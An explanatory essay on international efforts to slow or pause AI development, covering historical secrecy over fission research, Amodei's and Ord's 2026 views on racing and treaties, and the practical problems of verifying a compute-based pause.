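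Attempts to withhold research on nuclear fission had mixed results. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, not to publish results relevant to a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway. Within days of their April paper, two German scientists wrote to the war ministry in Berlin about a new kind of explosive. Szilard had more success the next year, when he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists got their own graphite measurements wrong and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get.

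### Changing views in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was so simple that its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. If one company refused to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to make them comply. He thought democracies could at most deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

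By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. His new reasons made slowing down more urgent but not obviously easier, and he had not found a way to make China comply. He proposed starting with steps that didn't require China's compliance, which he thought the United States could take without losing its lead. In November he still rejected a halt, though he applauded the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

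So he changed his mind about slowing down, but not about whether authoritarian rivals would exploit a halt. The size of the lead limits this compromise. If its rival's speed doesn't change, a country that is a year ahead and cuts its speed by a quarter loses its lead in four years. If it cuts its speed in half, it loses the lead in two. After that, it falls behind unless it speeds up again or persuades the rival to slow down.

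In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord argued that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, though he expected a quick deal on self-improving AI to be harder. He said that people who call a treaty impossible assume the danger will stay as abstract and controversial as it is now, but that if progress is gradual, leaders will see what existing systems can do and fear for their own families and countries. He also thinks trying to win the race is a poor plan, because if one country were close to a technology that could neutralise the other's nuclear weapons, the other would have a strong reason to attack first.

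In terms of Grace's game, Ord predicts that governments' estimates of *p* will rise past the point where racing is always the better choice. Amodei's change of mind after the Hugging Face attack suggests that this can happen. But an event that shows what AI can destroy also shows what it can do for its owner, so governments may want it more as they come to fear it more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. Nobody has much evidence either way, because the two governments have never seriously negotiated one. Grace objects, with some justification, that people who take on the enormous task of making superintelligence safe often dismiss slowing it down as too ambitious.

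Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because work resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides the case for ending it is compelling. He admits he doesn't know exactly where to set the limit. He also worries that a moratorium could leave many companies crowded just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it ends.

### What verification would require

Each side in an agreement needs to know that the other is complying, and to detect cheating early enough to respond. This is easier when the technology requires something large that inspectors can count. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a verified pause on AI in which each country would declare its computing power and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies would train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. By contrast, finding a small biology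 laboratory would require the kind of surveillance that makes Bostrom's remedy so unattractive.

The time available to respond to a violation can shrink even while both countries comply with the agreement. If they keep building data centres during the pause, a country that later breaks the agreement can advance much faster than it could have at the start. Suppose a secret project would need a year to gain a decisive lead with today's computers. If computing power doubles every year, the same project would need about six weeks if it began after a three-year pause. Inspectors would have to work eight times as fast, or the agreement would have to limit the number of chips as well as their use.

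Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Researchers have estimated that they cut the computing power needed for a given language model by roughly two-thirds each year in the recent past. If that continues, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years and be far easier to hide.

Whether the dangerous system already exists also matters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control all the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than controlling the hardware needed to train it. An agreement is therefore easier to verify before anyone has the technology, but that is also when governments have the least evidence that they need one.

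Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers, they needed a way to prove the planes were gone. Somebody eventually suggested sawing them in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side could see them from above. Countries might similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips, which would prove that those chips were gone, but not that a country had declared all the chips it owned.

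Detection may matter most near the end of a race, when a cheat could win outright before anyone reacted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows a race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on what happens when inspectors find a violation. The Baruch Plan failed partly over this question.
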